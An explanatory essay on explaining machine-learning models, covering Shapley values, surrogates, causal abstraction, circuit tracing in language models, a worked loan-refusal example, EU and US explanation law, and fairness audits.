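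The second measure, *distance irrelevance*, groups the pairs by their difference, a - b, and takes the standard deviation of the correct answer's score within each group. It then divides the average of these standard deviations by the standard deviation over all pairs. A result near 0 means the difference accounts for nearly all the variation in the score, as the pizza formula predicts. The result was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

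Distance irrelevance uses only the networks' output scores, so anyone who can see the scores can detect this particular difference without looking inside the networks, though someone who saw only the answers would find no difference. Attributions for the scores might also differ between the networks, but they would only divide the credit between a and b, and those two numbers can't describe a calculation on a circle.

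Zhong and colleagues then removed everything except one circle from the numbers' internal coordinates. The pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it was zero when the difference between a and b put the two numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle. With three circles, accuracy recovered to 91.4%. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference, and with three circles it was 100%. When the researchers isolated a circle in the pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

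The pizza network also had three more circles, arranged so that numbers nearly opposite on one of the main circles were close together on one of these. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these extra circles play little part in the network's final answers, although they look like a repair for the algorithm's weakness. The network was right only 16.7% of the time with these circles alone. Interventions are necessary because a structure can be clearly visible inside a network and hardly affect its output.

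The algorithm a network learned depended on its width and how much attention it had, and the change from one algorithm to the other was sharp. Many networks learned neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy placed the numbers on circles, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the other algorithms unexplained.

#### Different at one level, alike at another

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks share a more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies, for example, that the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 identify any number below 12. In both kinds of network, a group of units responds to numbers at roughly regular intervals, such as every fourth number. Each group narrows the answer to several candidates, and together the groups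 identify one. The match to the theorem is only approximate because the modulus, 59, is prime and can't be split into smaller factors.

This is consistent with the earlier finding, because whether two networks "use the same algorithm" depends on how detailed the description is. At the coarsest level, an algorithm is just a table of answers, so two networks that give the same answers use the same algorithm by definition. Attributions and surrogates fitted to the answers can describe networks only at this level.

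### Shapley values for internal parts

Parts of a network can be the players in a Shapley calculation, just as contributors of training data can. In network A, the parts that feed the output are a direct connection from x1, another from x2, and the hidden unit. If a part contributes zero when turned off, the output is the sum of the parts' contributions, and each part's Shapley value is the amount it adds. At (1,1), these values are 1.5, 2 and -2. In network B, the connection from x1 gets 1.5 and the hidden unit gets 0. The values in each network add up to 1.5, but they show that the two networks reach this output differently.

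As with features, the result depends on the baseline. Each hidden unit's activation averages 0.25 over the four rows. If turning a unit off means setting it to this average, A's unit gets -1.5 at (1,1). B's unit is inactive there but still gets -0.5, because the score is lower than it would be if the unit had its average activation.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) used averages of this kind to study Inception-v3, a version of the image classifier mentioned earlier. The players were its 17,216 filters, small pattern detectors that the network applies across an image. The value function was the network's accuracy when only the filters in a set were working, so a filter's Shapley value measures its contribution to overall performance rather than to a single prediction.

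Plain permutation sampling is slow with so many filters. Ghorbani and Zou cut the work in two ways, each by about a factor of ten. They stopped going through a permutation once so many filters were missing that the network barely functioned, because adding or removing one more filter then makes no difference. They also stopped sampling a filter once its confidence interval was clearly above or below the cut-off for the 100 most important filters. This identifies the most important filters quickly but leaves the other values less precise.

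They then removed the filters with the highest values:

| Filters removed | Accuracy of Inception-v3 |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Top 10 | 38% |
| Top 20 | 8% |
| 20 at random | no change |

Removing the 30 or so filters that Neuron Shapley ranked highest reduced the network to guessing. With filters chosen by *conductance*, which extends integrated gradients to internal units, it took twice as many. Neuron Shapley therefore finds parts that the network can't do without, but it doesn't show what they compute. More of its top 100 filters were in the early layers, where filters respond to simple features such as colour and texture, and damage there spreads to every later layer.

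Changing the value function can reveal which filters matter for a particular class. Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on a single class as the value function and excluded filters that mattered generally. Removing the top 40 filters then badly damaged the network's ability to recognise that class but left its overall accuracy intact. For zebras, one critical filter responded to diagonal stripes. For dumbbells, one responded to the shape of a dumbbell and another to people with visible arms, who often appear in photographs of dumbbells. People inferred these descriptions from the images that activated each filter most strongly, so the descriptions are less certain than the ablation results.

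A third value function was accuracy on a set of faces chosen to represent men and women with lighter and darker skin equally. The network, a smaller one trained to classify faces by gender, correctly classified only 54.7% of the black women. After Ghorbani and Zou removed the filters with the most negative values, it correctly classified 81.9% of them, and average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. An attribution for one photograph might have shown which pixels led to an error, but not which filters to remove.

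A similar repair to Inception-v3 was less complete. An attack that makes tiny changes to images originally succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Removing 16 filters cut that rate to 0.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on normal images from 74% to 67%. The modified network was still vulnerable to a new attack designed with knowledge of the change.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy in Attention* (2026) applies the formula to TinyLlama, a small open language model, treating its 704 attention heads as players on 500 school maths problems. It approximates their Shapley values from pairs of heads and finds the most important heads in layers 8 to 16 of 22. This shows roughly where the computation happens, but it is far from explaining how the model does arithmetic.

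*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) treats a single attention head's queries, keys and values as the three players. The values are the information the head passes on once the queries and keys have matched. Each player can come from the original prompt or a contrasting one, which gives only eight combinations, so the Shapley values can be computed exactly. They add up to the head's total effect. The paper uses them to weight the connections leading into the head, as one step in tracing which parts of the model affect each other.

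### Simplified models of internal parts

A surrogate can also imitate a network's intermediate values as well as its output. In *causal abstraction*, the analyst proposes a simple algorithm, specifies which part of the network holds each of the algorithm's variables, and checks whether the algorithm and the network respond the same way to interventions.

A natural proposal for network A's algorithm is "add 1.5 for an existing customer and 2 for a guarantor, then subtract 2 if both are true". The variable "both are true" should correspond to A's hidden unit. An *interchange intervention* tests this by taking the unit's value from one input and inserting it while the network processes another. Inserting the unit's value at (0,0), which is 0, into the run on (1,1) makes the network output 3. The algorithm also gives 3 when "both are true" is set to false.

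There are 16 ways to combine a source input with a receiving input, and A agrees with the algorithm on all of them. If the analyst assigns the same variable to B's hidden unit, B agrees on only 8, and 4 of those are trivial because the source and receiving inputs are the same. The proportion of combinations on which a network agrees with the algorithm is its *interchange intervention accuracy*, which is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. On a measure based only on outputs, the algorithm would get a perfect score for both networks.

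In a large network, one variable in a hypothesized algorithm may be spread over many units, so researchers use an automatic search to find the combination of units that best fits the variable. They still have to come up with the algorithm themselves.

Interventions can mislead as well. If the analyst sets B's hidden unit to 1 at (1,1), the output rises to 3. But the unit is always inactive for existing customers, so the intervention activates a pathway that the network never uses for them. Researchers who search for variables in language models have disagreed over a similar concern about "dormant pathways".

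#### Replacement models

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built simplified models of two Anthropic language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer model. A transformer alternates attention heads with blocks of ordinary hidden units, which are hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers trained a replacement for these blocks, with units that are only rarely active. These units are called features in the paper and *learned features* here, to avoid confusion with input features. Many correspond to something a person can name, such as "the word Digital" or "a number ending in 6".

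The training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active learned features

where λ sets how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. This is the usual trade-off between fidelity and brevity in a surrogate, applied to each block's output instead of the model's final answer. Like the simplified transformers that Friedman and colleagues tested, the replacement keeps the original attention heads.

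| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Learned features in the largest replacement | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

With the largest replacement in place, the 18-layer model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) was the same as before in 50% of the test cases. Small errors in each block add up over the layers. The test left out cases where the original model was wrong or at least 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text could be higher. Even so, a surrogate that disagreed with a bank's model half the time would be of little use.

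For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*, which adds each block's error back in and fixes the attention patterns at their original values. Its output for that prompt then matches the original model's exactly. The method guarantees this match, much as completeness guarantees that attributions add up, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

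The result is an *attribution graph*, whose nodes include the prompt's tokens, the active learned features, the errors and the possible outputs. Each edge shows how much one node directly adds to another. With attention fixed, the input to a learned feature is the sum of its incoming edges, so each edge is the Shapley value of its source node if turning that node off means setting its contribution to zero. The graph applies attribution to each step inside the model, whereas an ordinary attribution goes straight from input to output.

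The error nodes show how much remains unexplained. In one representative graph, the *replacement score* was 0.61, meaning that about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced to the prompt's tokens through learned features. The rest came from error nodes. A version of the surrogate that replaced each layer separately had a replacement score of only 0.37 for the same prompt. A more lenient measure, which Ameisen and colleagues call *completeness*, gives credit for partly explained steps and was 0.80 for the first graph. It is unrelated to the completeness of feature attributions, which means that they add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline.

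#### How Haiku adds two numbers

One of these graphs traces how Haiku completes "36+59=". An input attribution could credit each number or digit. In the graph, some learned features track the approximate size of the sum, and others use the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute the answer's last digit, 5. The two routes run in parallel and combine near the end to produce 95.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the learned features for a final 6, the route for the last digit broke down, but the route for the approximate size was mostly unaffected. The model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. When they suppressed the features for a final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92. There is good evidence for the separate routes, but not for the idea that the disrupted route adds the remaining digit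 to itself.

Across many prompts, the graphs' estimates of how strongly one learned feature influenced another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature when the first was removed from the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers. The graphs are a good source of hypotheses about individual steps but describe long chains of steps less reliably.

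The replacement may also shorten the chain. In the version Ameisen and colleagues prefer, one learned feature can contribute to all later layers at once. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", replacing each layer separately produced a path through seven learned features about Copenhagen, while the preferred version reduced these to features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but if the original model passes the information along step by step, with features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other on the way, it hides those steps. The penalty on active features may encourage such shortcuts, since one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than seven.

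Fixing the attention patterns leaves another gap, because the graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which made the method available for open models, describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps a model took. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, makes a similar point more generally, stating that a low reconstruction error does not establish a complete explanation of the mechanism and that the proposed parts need testing by intervention.

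### Several explanations for one network

Networks A and B show that different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. A single network can also have several explanations, even when an analyst can see every part of it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then counted the explanations that passed the usual tests.

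XOR can be computed in many ways, such as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or "the first is 1 and the second is not, or the reverse". Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each algorithm's intermediate variables might be. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the network that had perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so they could not tell from this test which one the network used.

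They also worked in the opposite order, first finding *circuits* and then interpreting them. A circuit is a part of the network with a path from input to output, and they counted it as perfect if it gave every correct answer with the rest of the network deleted. For each of the 85 perfect circuits, they looked for ways to read its units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the units' values. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

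The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, probably because it left less unused capacity. Large language models are much bigger than these networks and are trained on many more tasks, so it is hard to say whether they would have more explanations or fewer.

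The count of 85 circuits depends on a fairly weak test, which shows only that a circuit's parts are enough to produce the answer on their own. The full network may rely on other parts instead. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, which would probably eliminate many of the 85. Choosing the smallest circuit did not identify a single explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is reason enough to reject an explanation in favor of another.

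The perfect matches for two different algorithms are more troubling, because interchange interventions are among the stricter tests in use. These tests can still rule out some explanations. In the earlier example, they showed that B's hidden unit does not represent "both are true", which no measurement of B's outputs on the four rows could have shown. Several explanations may pass, and whether that matters depends on how someone plans to use them. If they all predict the same result from deleting a unit, the engineer can delete it without choosing between them. Otherwise, she can try the deletion on a copy of the network and see which explanations were wrong.

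## Choosing a method for a given question

Many questions about a bank's model, like the engineer's question about a hidden unit, have a decisive test, and it helps to pick the test before the method. Bilodeau and colleagues treat each question as a choice between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". A question like "what matters to this model?" has no clear wrong answer, so almost any chart can seem to answer it.

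| Question | Method | Result that would refute the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why does this score differ from the average? | Shapley values, with a stated baseline and value function | The leading features change with a new sample of baseline rows |
| What change would reverse this decision? | Counterfactual search on the original model | The model still refuses the changed application |
| What will the model do on unseen cases? | The original model itself, or a surrogate if people need a rule | The surrogate's errors on new cases from the relevant group exceed the stated tolerance |
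| Does the model use a forbidden or spurious feature? | Direct queries that change only that feature | "No" fails if a single output changes; "yes" fails if none ever does |
| How does a network compute its answer? | Interventions on its internal parts | Changing a part doesn't have the predicted effect |

A *counterfactual search* looks for the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision. Shapley values and surrogate models don't do this reliably, and they can't answer the last question in the table.

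The third row needs a caveat, because anyone who can run the original model on a new case should do that and get the exact answer. A surrogate is useful when a loan officer has to anticipate decisions without a computer, or when an auditor wants to write down the bank's policy in practice.

### A refused loan

Suppose the refused applicant scored 550 and the bank's cut-off is 575. The bank compares her with one typical applicant, who has no missed payments, has lived at the same address for ten years, earns slightly less than she does and scores 600. In this invented model, two missed payments take 25 points off the score. Living at an address for under two years does not lower the score by itself, but it takes another 30 points off for anyone with two missed payments. Her higher income adds 5 points.

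Her missed payments therefore subtract 25 points if they come before the short stay in the order and 55 if they come after it, so their Shapley value is the average, -40. The short stay subtracts either 0 or 30 points, so its value is -15. With the 5 points added for income, the attributions sum to -50, which matches the 50-point gap. These are the three numbers the applicant received at the start, and they are correct.

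The auditor's surrogate tree classifies her as a refusal after two tests, because she has missed more than one payment and her income is 60,000 or less. The tree does not test length of stay because so few applicants have both a short stay and missed payments that pruning removed that branch.

For the counterfactual search, the bank lists the features she could change and a few realistic values for each. With five features and four new values each, there are 20 single changes and 160 pairs of changes, which a computer can test in moments. The search can stop early here because a single change is enough.

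| Change to her application | Natural reading of the explanation | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months at her address | Shapley values: 565, refused | 580, approved |
| No missed payments | Shapley values: 590, approved | 605, approved |
| Income of 61,000 | Surrogate tree: approved | 570, refused |

She would conclude from the attributions that she should fix the missed payments, but she can't erase them. Waiting six months would be enough, but she wouldn't guess that from the small attribution for length of stay. If she had followed the tree, she would have looked for a much better job and been refused again.

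A method that uses only the model's behaviour very close to her application would also fail. Her score doesn't change between 18 and 19 months, so the slope for length of stay is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues list this as a known weakness of gradients and LIME, which may be unreliable for questions about changes outside the neighbourhood they examine.

Before telling the applicant to wait six months, the bank should run the model on the application she would submit then. She will be older and her missed payments will be further in the past, and either change might also affect her score. The test applies only to the current model, which the bank may have replaced by then, so she would be wise to ask whether the bank will honor the result.

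### What the law requires

The closest legal case to hers began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The firm told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had received equal weight. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was too little information, and the question of what else the firm had to tell her reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in CK's position a genuine right to an explanation.

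The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the applicant's data, and she must be able to understand it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had recommended that CK receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different entries count the same. In the loan case, the intervals would have been the useful part, because they would have shown the applicant that the model's threshold is at two years.

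The Court suggests that, for credit profiles, it may be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is almost exactly what the tested change does. But the Court leaves the decision to the national court, so a bank can't assume that one counterfactual always satisfies the duty. The explanation must also let her understand which of her personal data the firm used, and a list of Shapley values with a plain description of each feature would help.

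A path through a surrogate tree looks hardest to defend. The bank did not apply the tree's procedure to anyone, and even where the tree gives the same decision, it may do so for a different reason. CK's case is a warning against explanations that don't match the actual profiling. According to the Austrian court, the information the firm gave her suggested that she was creditworthy, while the profile behind the refusal had the opposite result. The Court of Justice of the European Union says the firm must explain how it obtained the result of the actual profiling.

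Firms often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a firm that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A national law can't exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

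#### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right in CK's case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer had reviewed the score and made the decision, the bank might argue that the right doesn't apply. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, is wider in this respect. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, if the decisions significantly affect a person in a way that person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

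It is not entirely clear whether she can use the article today. A consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) says the article applies from 2 August 2026. Parliament and Council then amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act still became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind now start on 2 December 2027.

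The adopted text from the Council of the European Union (2026) postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter and the amendments don't change it, so it appears to have applied since August. But Article 86 depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the rules for that classification are in the postponed sections. A bank could plausibly argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and an applicant could plausibly reply that the article refers directly to the Act's list of uses.

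If a system is already in use before the high-risk rules start, the Act also applies to its operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. Public authorities are an exception and have until August 2030 to comply. A private bank that doesn't significantly change its model's design might stay outside Article 86 for years. An applicant who receives a fully automated refusal in October 2026 has a much stronger legal basis under the GDPR than under the Act.

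#### American notices

American law requires something closer to the Shapley list. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long required a lender who refuses credit to give specific principal reasons, either in the notice of refusal or on request. Under its official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without stating how long would have been enough.

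For scoring systems, the commentary allows the lender to give as reasons the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either the average for all applicants or the average for people who only just passed. In Shapley attribution, these would be two different baselines, and they can produce different reasons for the same refusal. For example, the people who only just passed may also have missed payments, in which case the applicant's missed payments would count for less when compared with that group.

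The regulation itself requires lenders to give reasons, so the duty doesn't depend on guidance the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has issued or withdrawn. In the loan case, a compliant notice could name missed payments and length of residence without telling the applicant that six more months at the same address would reverse the decision.

### Looking for a forbidden feature

If the bank's model has a column for sex, an auditor can switch that entry for 1,000 randomly chosen applicants and leave everything else unchanged. A single changed score proves that the model uses the column. If no score changes, she can say with 95% confidence that switching the entry would change the scores of fewer than about 0.3% of such applicants. The same method works for a spurious feature such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, if she can remove the watermark without disturbing the rest of the image.

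Deleting the sex column doesn't ensure that a model ignores sex, because other features can stand in for it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a way to test for this with Shapley values. The auditor computes the attributions for many applicants, then trains a second classifier to predict each applicant's sex from the attributions alone. If it does better than chance, the features contribute differently to the model's predictions for men and women.

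Such a test can detect differences in treatment that do not show up in approval rates. A model might favour women on one feature and penalise them by the same amount on another, so that both sexes have equal approval rates while facing different rules.

However, the test also flags models that many people would consider fair. Suppose the score depends only on income, and men in the data earn more on average. Income's attribution rises with income, so the second classifier can predict sex from it better than chance, even though a man and a woman with the same income get the same score. Ferrara counts this indirect dependence as unequal treatment. A positive result therefore shows that the groups' attributions differ, but the auditor still has to decide whether income is a legitimate reason for the difference.

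Another method in the same thesis, called CONDOR, helps with that decision. It removes from a ranking of applicants whatever the legitimate features can account for, does the same for the protected attribute, and tests whether the two remainders are related. A relationship would suggest that the model treats people differently even when their legitimate features are alike. The auditor needs the inputs, the protected attribute and the ranking, but not access to the scoring function. The auditor also has to decide which features are legitimate, and a bank and a campaign group would probably choose differently.

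All such comparisons are less reliable when a group is small. A common rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, flags a disparity when one group's approval rate is less than 80% of another's. If the true approval rate is 70% for everyone, the approval rate in a sample of 15 people from a small group will fall below the 56% threshold by chance about 13% of the time. Ferrara proposes replacing fixed thresholds with statistical tests that adapt to the group's size, and marking the range in which there are too few data to detect unfairness at all.

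### What people do with explanations

Even a correct explanation can mislead its readers. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists working with SHAP and with additive models, then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The participants build models for a living, so a refused applicant is unlikely to understand the same chart better.

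Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured understanding more directly. They asked 32 trained participants to predict a model's outputs, showed them explanations, and then asked them to predict outputs for new inputs. They tested five kinds of explanation on text and tabular data. LIME clearly improved participants' accuracy on tabular data, by about 11 percentage points, but most of the other combinations showed no reliable benefit. Participants' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them. A bank that chooses explanations by asking customers which they prefer could easily pick one that doesn't help them understand the model.

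SHAP's most popular chart summarizes a whole model by ranking features on the average size of their attributions over the training data. This ranking can hide features that are rarely important but matter a great deal when they are. For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers about their work with tools like SHAP. All ten used this kind of ranking, and several knew about this limitation.

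Suppose a record of bankruptcy moves the score by 50 points for one applicant in a hundred and by nothing for the rest. Its average is 0.5 points, so it ranks below a feature that moves everyone's score by one point. Ranking features by the range of their attributions, the highest minus the lowest, would put bankruptcy well ahead.

Okeson and colleagues then ran a study with seven developers. The developers saw the usual ranking and answered questions about a model, then saw rankings based on four different summaries and reconsidered their answers. The extra rankings made them less certain that they understood the model, because they noticed more of its complications. They also worried about how long it would take to compare several rankings in their daily work.

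Interviews with seven people can't establish the size of an effect, and these recorded how sure the participants felt, not how often they were right. But less certainty is probably an improvement if the first ranking made them too confident. An easier remedy is to give readers something they can test. For example, the bank could let the applicant change her entries and see the new score, which would show her the jump at two years without a chart.

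### Training a readable model instead

All these difficulties come from explaining one model with something else. The bank could avoid many of them by training a readable model on its own records of who repaid and using that model to make the decisions. Okeson and colleagues mention decision trees, points systems and additive models as common choices.

A lender that wants to replace a complex model with a simpler one should fit the new model to real repayments rather than to the old model's scores. In Eshbaugh's test on medical costs, the linear surrogate predicted the actual costs less well than a linear model fitted directly to them.

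A readable model may be less accurate than a complex one on a particular dataset, but it doesn't have to be. Rudin's three-rule alternative to COMPAS, for example, showed no measurable loss of accuracy. A bank can compare the two kinds of model by testing both on past borrowers held back from training. Suppose that, out of 2,000 borrowers, the complex model classifies 1,640 correctly and the readable one 1,630. They disagree on 110, of which the complex model gets 60 right and the readable one 50. A lead of ten cases out of 110 is about what chance would produce, so the bank would have little reason to prefer the complex model. If the split were 80 to 30, the bank would have to weigh the complex model's greater accuracy against the other's readability.

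Sometimes a complex model can't be replaced with an interpretable one. An auditor can't use a new model to find out why the old one rejected applicants last year. A firm that buys scores from a vendor may have no records to train its own model on. Complex networks are also hard to avoid for photographs and free text, where a model with a separate curve for each pixel or word would be inaccurate and unreadable. Whichever model lenders use, they have repayment data only for the people they approved.

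In the loan case, though, a readable model is easy to build. The invented model fits on a card. It starts at 600, subtracts 25 for two missed payments, subtracts another 30 if the applicant has also lived at her address for less than two years, and adds 5 for an income like hers. She could work out from the card that six more months at her address would raise her score to 580. Her lawyer might also ask why a bank should consider how long she has lived there, since people who move frequently tend to be young or new to the country.
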